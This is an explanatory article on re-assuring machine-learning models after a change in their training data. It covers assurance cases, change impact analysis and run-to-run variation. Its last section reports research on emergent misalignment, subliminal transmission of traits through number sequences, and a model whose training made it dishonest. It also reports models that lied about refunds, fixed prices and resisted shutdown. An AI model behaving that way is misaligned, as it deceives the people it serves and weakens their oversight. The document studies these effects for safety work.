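# Identifying which parts of a machine-learning model are affected by a change in its development data

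## What an assurance case rests on, and why retraining unsettles it

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Carmakers and hospitals use such models where a mistake can injure someone, and they first gather evidence that the model is safe enough for the job. That evidence concerns one particular model. If the developers later collect more examples or correct errors in them, they usually train again, which produces a different model. Someone then has to work out how much of the old evidence still holds.

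Repeating every check is cautious but slow and expensive. The alternative is to find out what the change in the data affected and reassess only that. Safety engineers have long had a routine for doing this with ordinary software. Machine learning mostly lacks such a routine so far, because of how training works and how safety arguments use evidence.

### How training turns data into a model

Most of the models that safety engineers have dealt with so far come from supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, such as a camera frame, and each y is a label, the right answer for that input, usually supplied by a person. An unknown function f maps each input to its label, so that y =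 f(x). Training is the search for a function h that approximates f. Writing h by hand is impractical because a single frame of high-definition video holds more than six million numbers.

In a neural network, h is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers that the network multiplies by are its weights, and there can be millions or billions of them. They start out random. The computer runs a small batch of examples through the network and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the labels. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a slight change in that weight, and adjusts all the weights at once:

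new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the loss over the batch)

Here η is a small step size, and the gradient is a list with one entry per weight. Each example therefore contributes an entry for every weight, although some entries may be zero. The computer repeats this step with batch after batch, often many thousands of times, until the loss stops falling. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so one extra example early in training alters the starting point of every later step. The starting weights and the order of the examples are also random, so two runs on identical data produce different models.

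A low loss on the training set proves little, because a network can fit the peculiarities of its examples and then do badly on new ones, so developers keep other data back. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three sets. Developers use the first, the training and validation data, to fit the weights and choose between settings. They use the second, the internal test data, to check candidate models. A separate team gathers the third, the verification data, and hides it from the developers. This set is used to find realistic conditions in which the model fails.

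Hawkins and colleagues use "development data" only for the first set. A wider sense, covering all the data used to build and check a model, is more useful for studying change, because a change to any of these data can undermine a safety argument. For example, adding verification images doesn't change the model's weights, but it may show that the model never met its requirement.

### Claims, evidence and the six stages of AMLAS

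An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulations and standards in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control have required such cases for years. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three building blocks. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A broad claim ("the detector is safe for this car") rarely has direct evidence, so engineers split it into narrower claims until a test, an analysis or a record can settle each one. They also write down the context and the assumptions, such as that the car is driven only in daylight, because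 the argument holds only where those hold.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, adapts this practice to machine-learning components. Its six stages run alongside development, and at the end of each the team fills in a template for that stage's part of the argument. Paterson and colleagues work through the stages for a stop-sign detector.

In the first stage, scoping, the team uses the safety requirements of the whole vehicle to decide what the detector must do. It must detect a stop sign, in the right place, in 95% of the frames where one stands within 80 metres, and report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames. In the second stage, the team turns this into something measurable on a model. It requires a mean average precision (a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position) of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obscuration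 and damage to the sign.

In the third stage, data management, the team has to show that the data are relevant to the place of use, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team must find and remove the signs that don't occur on British roads. The set also has too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. In the fourth stage, model learning, the developers train many candidate models, check them against the internal test data, choose one and record their reasons.

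In the fifth stage, verification, people independent of the developers run the chosen model on the hidden data and, where the mathematics allows, prove properties of it. In an illustrative plot, the stop-sign detector drops below 0.90 once artificial fog passes a level of 0.5, so the team must argue that real fog stays below that level in normal operation. The last stage is deployment. The car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so the team reruns the verification on the car's hardware.

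The central claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements, and the template for this claim names one specific model and three specific data sets as its context. If another model replaces that one, the existing test results still describe the old model. Hawkins and colleagues therefore tell teams to repeat the deployment stage for every later update. Other evidence depends less on the model's weights. For example, if trained staff labelled the original images carefully, those labels are as accurate after retraining as before. Partial reassessment is conceivable because of this difference.

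AMLAS is well established as guidance, but there is less measured evidence of its results. Paterson and colleagues list applications to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. They also say that their paper is mainly conceptual, and they leave open how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements. They aim AMLAS at conventional supervised models rather than large language models. The basis for assurance is weaker still for generative systems. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what these models can do after training, and that behaviour can change qualitatively with fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data. The owner of an application may also depend on another company's model, which that company can update without notice, so the owner cannot keep the assured configuration fixed.

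### Why the routine for ordinary software breaks down

Safety engineers use change impact analysis to work out what a change to a software system affects and what they must check again. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, makes this analysis compulsory. According to Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, the analysis must determine which software modules a modification affects and which earlier safety activities the team has to repeat.

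Borg and colleagues interviewed 14 engineers at a company that makes industrial control systems with more than a million lines of code. Before committing a code change, a developer there fills in a form with twelve questions. These include which files the change modified, which library items it affects, which documents need updating, and which test cases need to be run. The completed forms become part of the safety case. The engineers spent roughly 50 to 100 hours a year on this work, on average.

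Change impact analysis works because the dependencies can be read from the code. *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada* (2016) describes them for Ada, a programming language with a long history in safety-critical systems. Package A depends on package B if A's specification or body relies on B. Tracing these links from the changed package to the packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly, gives a list of everything the change could affect. Anything not on the list can keep its old test results.

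This kind of analysis uses only the text of the program, so it has to allow for every possible behaviour and errs on the side of caution. If it is too cautious, it concludes that everything must be retested, which is of little use to a developer checking a day's work. Engineers can narrow the list of what to retest by recording which code runs during tests, but the list then covers only behaviour that somebody has already observed.

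When applied to a neural network, the cautious version of the analysis always concludes that everything must be retested. Under the update rule above, an added training image may affect any of the weights, and each weight can affect nearly all outputs because every input passes through the same network. The source code doesn't help narrow this down, since it can be identical before and after retraining.

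A change in the data that can move a weight may not move it by an amount that matters. An added image, for example, may shift a given weight only in the eighth decimal place. Dependence in a network comes in degrees, which developers can try to estimate or measure even though nobody can read them off the code. The dense connections also result partly from the usual way of training, which developers can change. They can freeze part of a network during retraining, or split the data among several models that exchange no information, as in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), so that any one data point is used to train only one of them.

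When asked about the major difficulties of impact analysis, none of the engineers interviewed named the source code. They struggled with requirements, documents and the choice of test cases, and one said of the form, "I'm not sure whether my answers are true or not". Even with readable code, they needed judgement to trace a changed component to the affected part of the argument, and this difficulty carries over to machine learning.

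### Transfer assurance

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) write that current practice calls for a full assessment and a new safety case after every retraining, because nobody can reliably predict what even a small change in the development data will do to a model. They want the effort to be proportionate to the change. They base their approach, transfer assurance, on transfer learning, in which developers keep large parts of a trained network fixed and relearn only some layers on new data. Similarly, engineers keep parts of the assurance case fixed and reassess the others.

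The process has three stages. The first, initial development, follows AMLAS and adds a set of monitors. The team searches the finished assurance case for conditions that would invalidate the argument if they changed, and builds a monitor for each. For example, if a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, its case includes that fact as context, and a monitor should flag any voice that isn't an adult's. For a road-sign detector, a simple moisture sensor can show when the fog is thicker than the tests covered. Satellite positioning can also help, because a 30 mph sign detected on a British motorway is most likely a false detection. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is difficult, since shifts in complex inputs such as images are hard to detect and the right answer is seldom available during operation.

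Change analysis begins when a monitor raises a trigger or a developer wants a better model. Picardi and colleagues expect people, not software, to then assess what the change means for the safety case, because the assessors need to know why the monitor exists and how the safety argument works. The assessors record their reasoning in a change impact report. They may decide to restrict where the system operates instead of retraining the model. If they retrain it, they should choose a method that keeps the later assurance work small.

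In redevelopment, the team retrains the model, repeats some of the AMLAS activities, updates the assurance case and the monitors, and puts the system back into service. If the change is a new subclass of object, the team has to justify how it collected and labelled the new data, but new assurance work on the historic data, or on frozen portions of the model, "may be unnecessary".

The impact assessment takes place before retraining, when there is no new model to examine, so the decision about what to leave alone is a forecast. It has to be checked once the new model exists, and Picardi and colleagues supply no method for that. They acknowledge that they know of no guidance on when to gather new data, when to label subclasses and when to restrict the scope of the case. Most important, their plan for transfer assurance is well organised but lacks its central step, because they had no "strategy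 for partial assurance of incrementally learnt models", meaning models that developers update from a predecessor instead of building afresh.

The step was still missing three years later. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists it among its research objectives: after a model is replaced, engineers should need to re-establish only the affected evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, already recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change, including fine-tuning, with targeted tests for minor changes and possibly a renewed evaluation of the system where core behaviour changes. This advice is sensible, but it presupposes that a team can tell a minor change from a major one, which is hard to do for a retrained network.

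### What "affected part" can mean

An invented example makes the problem concrete. A company has trained a pedestrian detector for a car on 100,000 images. It adds 4,000 images of wheelchair users and retrains on all 104,000, so that about one image in 26 is new. The detector has five requirements:

- daytime recall of at least 97%
- night recall of at least 95%
- recall for wheelchair users of at least 95%
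- at most one false alarm an hour
- a decision within 50 milliseconds

Recall is the share of the pedestrians present that the detector finds. If it finds TP pedestrians and misses FN, recall = TP / (TP + FN), so a detector that finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians has a recall of 95%. Recall does not account for false alarms. A detector that reported a pedestrian everywhere would score 100%, which is why the fourth requirement is needed.

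The company hopes that the new images have improved the detection of wheelchair users. The question of what else the images affected could be about any of three things, which people discussing retraining can easily confuse.

An affected part can be a region of behaviour, meaning the kinds of input on which the new detector acts differently from the old one, such as night scenes or people pushing bicycles. It can be a part of the network, meaning the weights, layers or internal patterns of activity that changed. It can also be a part of the argument, meaning the claims and evidence that no longer hold as they did. The company can tell which work to redo only from the third, but most available techniques measure one of the first two.

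Knowing how a model's behaviour has changed is not enough to determine which parts of the assurance argument are affected. If night recall falls but stays above 95%, the claim is still true, but the old test results are no longer evidence for it. The false-alarm claim covers every kind of scene the car drives through, so a new tendency to mistake shopping trolleys for wheelchairs could make it false even if all three recall figures stay the same. Some claims can fail with no change in behaviour. If a few of the 4,000 added images are also in the verification set, the claim that verification was independent of development is false.

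The network is an even less direct guide to which claims a change affects, because no layer serves only the night requirement. The same early layers process day scenes, night scenes and wheelchairs, so a change in one of them puts all the recall claims in doubt. Unchanged weights in a layer are little evidence that a claim still holds, because the layer feeds its output into later layers, and if those have changed, the detector can behave differently on any image.

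The three meanings can differ widely for the 50-millisecond requirement. If the company keeps the same network design, retraining may change every weight without changing the number of calculations in the network. That is a good reason to expect the timing to hold, but the claim concerns the whole component running on the car's own computer. Many detectors finish with a clean-up step that takes longer when there are more candidate boxes, and a retrained network may well propose more of them. Hawkins and colleagues note that a requirement with a real-time target can't be tested fully on the model alone, so the evidence has to come from tests on the hardware.

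## Describing the data change and measuring how much models vary without it

Before a team can say what a data change affected, it needs to know exactly what the change was and how much the model would have changed anyway through the randomness of training. Otherwise it can easily mistake a difference caused by the random starting weights for an effect of the data change.

### What a change record should contain

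A change record lists every example that the team added, removed, relabelled or reweighted (made to count for more or less in the loss). These changes can have different effects even when they seem interchangeable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested this on a simple classifier of clothing images whose training has a single best solution, so randomness could not affect the result. They ranked the training images by how much the model's output would change if they removed each one, and again by how much it would change if they gave each one extra weight. The two rankings differed, although both calculations were exact. An entry such as "reduced the effect of blurred images" is therefore too vague, because it could mean that the team removed the images or gave them less weight.

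The record should also give the training stage at which the data was added. Many models are pretrained on a large general data set and then fine-tuned on a smaller one, and the same thousand images can have different effects at each stage.

The record should also include the order of the examples, because the seed alone may not be enough to reconstruct it. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten versions of each of five small language models, each version with its own seed. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. They published the shuffled data for every seed so that others can see exactly what each model was trained on and when.

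Finally, the record should include everything else that changed at the same time. The appendix of *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a helpful level of detail. The paper's repeat runs used a later revision of the training code, which differed only in logging, timeouts and file names. Some runs used four graphics processors and others two. Both sides of the comparison had the same mix of processor counts, so this difference could widen the spread of results but not favour one side.

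Some of these side effects are unavoidable. In the invented example, the wheelchair images make the training set 4% larger. If the company keeps the same number of passes through the data, the network receives 4% more updates. If it keeps the same number of updates, each old image appears about 4% less often. Either choice is defensible, but the record should state which one the company made.

### When the test data change

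A test score is evidence of how a model performs on a particular kind of data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a sort of contract that covers the model's average performance on future data from the same distribution. If the team changes the test data, the contract covers a different distribution, and the old score no longer supports the claim about average performance, even if the weights haven't changed.

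Suppose the company finds that its annotators missed distant pedestrians in the night test images, and it adds the labels. The detector's output stays the same, but there are now more pedestrians for it to miss, so night recall may well fall. Or suppose the company adds wheelchair users to a general test set. Overall recall can then change just because the mix of pedestrians is different. In both cases the company should first run the old model on the new test data. If it compares the old model's score on the old test with the new model's score on the new test, it can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of changing the test.

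Rerunning doesn't help if test images have leaked into the training data. The model may have memorised those images, so the team has to replace them.

### Choosing what to compare the new model with

The obvious baseline is the old model already in the cars. Comparing the new model with it shows what the update will change on the road. The assurance case needs this comparison because it covers one specific model, and a newly missed pedestrian is equally dangerous whatever the cause. But the difference between the two models combines the effect of the new images with random variation and the effects of anything else that changed since the company trained the old one.

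To measure how the 4,000 new images change the typical result of training, the company needs to train several new models on the 100,000 old images and several more on all 104,000, using its current code and hardware for both groups. If the two groups differ by more than the models within each group do, the new images are the likely cause.

If the company made the new model by training the old one further, the baseline should be the old model trained for the same number of extra steps on only the old images, rather than fresh runs, because extra training changes a model even without new data. This baseline also needs several runs, since runs that start from the same model can end with different results. *WinDOM* (2026), on models that locate items on a computer screen, reports three training runs from the same saved copy of a model. The gap between their highest and lowest final accuracies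 was 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the test, while repeated evaluation of one model gave exactly the same score each time.

A team may also ask how this very model would have turned out without the new images. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate this question from how newly trained models would differ on average. To give it a definite answer, they fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that only the data can vary. If a team leaves those choices free, part of the outcome is unpredictable. Let f(w) be the output of a model trained on data set w, and f̂(w) a prediction of that output. The average squared error of the prediction is

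E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

Here E is the average over training runs. A better prediction method can shrink the first term on the right. The second term is the variance between runs, which knowing more about the data cannot reduce.

### Where run-to-run variation comes from

In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) separated the causes of variation between models by removing them one at a time. They trained a small image classifier five times under each condition and measured churn, the share of test images on which two models give different answers. On ordinary processors, churn was 8.0% when both the starting weights and the order of the data varied. It fell to 5.7% when only the starting weights were kept the same, to 7.9% when only the data order was, and to zero when both were. On graphics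 processors, which most developers use, churn was still 3.7% with both kept the same.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round each intermediate result, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. *Detectable by Design* (2026), on finding distinctive points on 3D objects, reports that for this reason the model's outputs differed by less than 0.0003 between two runs with the same seed, which was still enough to occasionally change which points were kept.

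Such small differences can grow during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network at a chosen point in training, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order with no other randomness. At the start of training, altering a single weight was enough to make the copies settle into separate solutions. The researchers confirmed this by measuring the loss along a straight line between the two sets of final weights and finding that it rose in the middle. The same alteration had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Fine-tuning was also usually more stable, but longer pretraining made it less stable in some language models.

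These results suggest that training the old and new models with the same seed, a common shortcut, does not isolate the effect of the data change. Added images alter the earliest updates, when the network is most sensitive, so the runs can diverge in much the same way as runs with different seeds.

Developers can still pair runs by seed and average the differences over several pairs. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) does this for object detectors trained with and without added generated images. Pairing sometimes cancels noise that both runs share. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a language model's baseline score varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but the gain from extra synthetic data varied by only 0.2. Pairing would probably help the invented detector less, because the same seed generally shuffles 104,000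 images into quite a different order than it does 100,000.

### How large the variation is

Models with similar accuracy can give different answers to the same inputs. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy, which could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of inputs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured this disagreement on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their models all reached about 76% accuracy, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 15.2% of the images. An image-by-image comparison of an old and a new model therefore also needs a baseline for how often models disagree without the data change.

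Models with equal test scores can also behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. They retrained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the seed, and then stress-tested them on particular groups or altered inputs. In every application, they found models that looked equivalent on the ordinary test but behaved differently on the stress tests. The company should therefore measure variation on each slice (a defined subset of inputs, such as night-time images), because night recall can vary even when overall recall is steady.

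Work from 2025 and 2026 finds much the same in language models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy at each model size was mostly steady across ten seeds. Agreement between seeds on individual answers was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The models are small and many of their answers are guesses, which probably lowers the agreement. Two of the fifty runs were outliers, both with sudden jumps in loss during training. At that rate, about four in five groups of five runs would contain no outliers.

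Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned one language model with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Two runs gave the same answer 98% of the time on a sentiment task but only 72% on a small reasoning task. The figures printed for their main example of hidden disagreement, a paraphrase task, can't be right. They report that the models averaged 90% accuracy and that two runs were both correct on only 52% of items, but two models that are each wrong on 10% of items must both be correct on at least 80%.

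Object detectors can vary much less between runs. *Order Matters* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points of average precision over three seeds on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. (The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a run from the mean.) But that score averages over 80 kinds of object, and a single slice may well vary more. A team also can't safely use a figure measured on a different network. *LUMA* (2026), which tests networks that outline objects in images, reports a standard deviation of 0.89 points for one network on COCO and between 0.13 and 0.15 for the others.

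Measures of safety and fairness can be far less stable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small Llama language model five times on the same data produced harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares how much the random seed and compression affect performance gaps between groups of speakers. The seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of training speech, but in only 6 with 960 hours. More data does not reliably reduce the variation, though, since it grew between 100 and 460 hours.

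### Data as a shift in a distribution of models

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training data contributed to a particular behaviour. The contribution is usually defined as a measurement, such as night recall, on a model trained with the data minus the same measurement on a model trained without them. This definition assumes that each data set leads to exactly one model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and the effect of the data as a change in that distribution.

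Let X be the measurement on a model trained with the data in question, and Y the measurement on one trained without them. Both vary from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest several ways to compare them:

- mean influence, E(X) − E(Y), is the difference between the averages
- variance increase, Var(Y) − Var(X), is the growth in spread when the team leaves the data out
- Wasserstein influence, W₂(X, Y), is the smallest typical distance by which the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other

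These measures can pick out different data. In a small artificial problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions far more scattered, so a team that looked only at averages would have missed it. In a test on handwritten digits, retraining confirmed predictions of which images could be removed to reduce the spread. The tests used small networks, so they show that such data exist but not how common they are for a model the size of a pedestrian detector.

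The distributional view also explains why the effect of a single example is so hard to measure. Removing one image from a large set barely shifts the distribution, so a comparison of two runs shows mostly noise. Researchers had concluded from such comparisons that attribution methods fail, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". (The attribution scores themselves also vary between runs, as *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) had found.)

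All of this takes the data set as given. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that a learner can also change its own future data. For example, a detector would do this if the company mainly collected frames on which the detector had low confidence.

### Ten runs of the invented detector

Suppose the company trains five detectors on the old images and five on the enlarged set, each with a different seed, and measures their night recall on the same test images. The figures are invented.

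| Training data | Night recall in five runs (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 old images | 96.1, 96.4, 95.8, 96.3, 95.9 | 96.1 | 0.25 |
| 104,000 images | 95.6, 95.9, 95.3, 95.8, 95.4 | 95.6 | 0.25 |

The mean falls by 0.5 points. To see whether chance could explain this, the company works out the standard error, which is the uncertainty in the difference between the two means. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 0.065 in each group, so

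standard error = √(0.065/5 + 0.065/5) ≈ 0.16

For two groups of five, a 95% interval extends about 2.31 standard errors either side of the difference. Here that is 0.5 ± 0.37, a fall of 0.13 to 0.87 points. The interval excludes zero, so the company can conclude that the data change lowered night recall, provided nothing else differed between the groups.

One run on each data set would not have been enough, because the company could have seen anything from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.1, depending on which two runs it compared. With this much variation, two runs on the same data would differ by at least 0.5 points about one time in six. To measure a shift a tenth as large with the same relative precision, the company would need several hundred runs on each data set.

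*Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (2026) uses the variation between runs to set the smallest difference it reports as real. With three runs per version and a pooled standard deviation of 0.094 points, the standard error of a difference between versions was 0.076 points. The paper does not claim differences smaller than twice that, or 0.15 points.

The company's interval covers only the randomness in training. All ten detectors were tested on the same images, and a different set of night scenes would have given somewhat different results. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) calls this sampling of test items the main source of uncertainty in benchmark scores. On its own benchmark, however, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training runs contributed about twice as much variation as the sampling of test items. The company should estimate both sources.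 It should also expect some false alarms. If it checks 20 slices with 95% intervals, about one will appear to have changed even if the new images had no effect.

This is a pure shift in the distribution of results. When the old and new results are each sorted from lowest to highest, every new result is exactly 0.5 points below the old result of the same rank, so the mean influence is −0.5, the spread is unchanged and the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. A wider spread could have been worse than this shift. If the images had left the mean at 96.1% but tripled the standard deviation, about one run in thirteen would have missed the 95% requirement, assuming the results follow a bell curve.

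All five new detectors meet the requirement, but the average margin has shrunk from 1.1 points to 0.6. The company will put only one of them in its cars and must verify that one separately. It should choose the model before seeing the verification results, since picking the best of five on the verification images would inflate the score.

### When a model is too costly to train twice

Ten runs may be affordable for a detector, but for the largest models even a second run can be out of reach. The cheapest substitute uses checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training anyway. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten language models that differed in their starting weights and ten that differed in the order of the data, each with a billion weights. They compared the variation between these models with how much the score of a single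 model wobbles over its last n checkpoints:

noise = (1/m̄) × √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1))

Here mᵢ is the score at checkpoint i and m̄ is the average score. Benchmarks with a larger wobble also tended to vary more between runs. The wobble accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in noise from starting weights, and 86% of the differences in noise from data order.

A team can therefore get a rough idea of the noise from one run. But strongly correlated quantities can still differ in size, so the team would need some repeated runs of a smaller model to convert one into the other. Many developers shrink the step size almost to zero at the end of training, which may make the last checkpoints look more alike than separate runs would. Checkpoints from a single run also can't show whether that run is an outlier.

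Another option is to run the whole comparison on small models. Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 to 750 million weights to predict which of two data sets would give the better model at around a billion weights. The predictions were more reliable on benchmarks where the differences between models were large compared with the noise. These results concern ranking data sets by general ability, and a small detector may not share a large one's weaknesses. If night recall falls in the small model, the company has good reason to look closely at the large one, but the absence of a fall is only weak evidence that the large model is unaffected.

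If the new data entered during fine-tuning, the team can keep the pretrained model fixed and repeat only the fine-tuning, with and without the new data. If the data entered during pretraining, repeating only the fine-tuning leaves out the variation from pretraining and may make the result look more certain than it is. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), which studies models of genetic sequences, measures variation from fine-tuning separately from variation due to pretraining.

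If none of this is possible, the team can still test the new model and should act on the results. A detector that misses more pedestrians at night is less safe whether the cause was the new images or the random seed. Without repeated runs, though, the team has no good reason to dismiss the extra misses as chance or to expect that removing the images would reverse them.

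## Predicting the affected behaviours from the data alone

Reading new data takes far fewer resources than training on them even once. Before retraining, a team could read the new examples, list the behaviours they seem relevant to, and plan to reassess only those. In the invented example, the team would list wheelchair recall because of the 4,000 images of wheelchair users. A careful team might add false alarms, because prams and shopping trolleys also have wheels. But if most of the new images show daytime scenes, the team would have no reason to add night recall, which fell by 0.5 points in the invented runs.

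This shortcut assumes that training on some examples mainly changes how a model handles similar inputs. Developers assume the same whenever they collect images of something a detector misses, and the assumption often holds. Since 2025, however, researchers have found that language models can change in ways that seem unrelated to the new data.

### Narrow data with broad effects

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a language model that learns to write code with security flaws also begins to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, produced the effect in GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned one copy on insecure code, a second on secure code, and a third on insecure code that the prompts had explicitly asked for. Only the first copy became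 misaligned. A reviewer who checked only the code would have had trouble telling which of the two insecure data sets would cause misalignment.

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more confusing result for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. The model's rate of unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose from 40.8% to 45.4% after training on insecure code, but rose more, to 47.9%, after training on secure code. The gap between the last two figures may be run-to-run variation. Still, a team that approved the secure code because it looked harmless would have missed a rise of seven percentage points.

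Another kind of surprise is called weird generalisation. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which training on outdated bird names made a language model behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The connection makes sense in hindsight, since outdated names suggest an author from that period. But a reviewer who saw only the bird names would be more likely to test the model's knowledge of birds than to ask it what year it is.

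In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data with no visible connection to it, whereas insecure code and old bird names at least contain a clue to the behaviours they affect. Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They kept only the plain sequences and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

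Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers. The teacher was the copy of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of students whose teachers were not misaligned. When students trained on worked solutions to school mathematics problems instead of numbers, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the comparison students. Each figure is an average over five training runs, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the results.

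Cloud and colleagues also put the owl teacher's numbers in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, and its preferences did not change. A language model asked to review the data may therefore find nothing, even if training on the same data would change that model.

The effect also depends on the starting weights. Students picked up a trait only from teachers that began as the same model or a closely matched one. The same list of numbers can therefore change one model's behaviour but not another's, so nobody could predict the effect by inspecting the data alone.

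A theorem in the same work explains how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and the student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step that lowers some loss L. The student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. Cloud and colleagues prove that the student's step never points against the teacher's. Unless the two steps are exactly at right angles, the student's step also lowers L, even though the student never saw the data used to compute L. The proof covers only a single small step, so it explains the direction of the change better than its size after full training.

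### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

Researchers designed or picked those data sets to study side effects, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case from ordinary product development. Anthropic had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, partly on business skills and on resisting other AI systems that try to exploit the model. It found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

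Anthropic says little about how it found the cause, only that it monitors and investigates the effects of different training environments. It doesn't say whether it trained a comparison model without the material, or how much of the dishonesty the material explained. Ye and colleagues describe the source as a business-skills dataset and say that the problem was discovered after deployment.

Removing the material had side effects too. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model running a simulated vending-machine business. Earlier Claude models had lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 did neither, but it still sometimes fixed prices. It also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices about twice as high.

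Anthropic attributes both Opus 4.8's better conduct and its weaker business results to the missing training. But Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also differ in other ways, and the missing training may not explain the whole loss. When Andon Labs reduced how much Opus 4.8 could reason, it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Someone who read the removed material could have predicted that the model would become easier to cheat, but the improvement in honesty would have been much harder to foresee.

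Distant effects can also be useful. Anthropic found that training on a small set of chats in which the model advises people on ethical dilemmas cut its rate of agentic misalignment (harmful actions while carrying out tasks on its own) to zero in tests. Developers may not be able to trace a behaviour to its cause. Anthropic searched the training of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, for the source of its biased reasoning in a cybersecurity incident, but could not identify a single root cause.

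### How well people and models guess the effect

Researchers knew of only a few dozen data sets with surprising side effects until Ye and colleagues built an automated search that found 6,575. Each set contains about 150 questions with answers, and training a small language model on it increases one of eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving and acting distressed. One set contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. An AI judge rated many of the sets as natural as real training data.

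Of the 6,575 data sets, 72% raised the behaviour in all five of the other models that the researchers trained, as well as in the model used in the search. The share fell to 53% among the sets whose effects were hardest to predict. The size of the collection suggests that such data sets are not isolated cases. It gives little indication of how often an ordinary data set has a hidden effect, because the researchers were searching for sets that had one.

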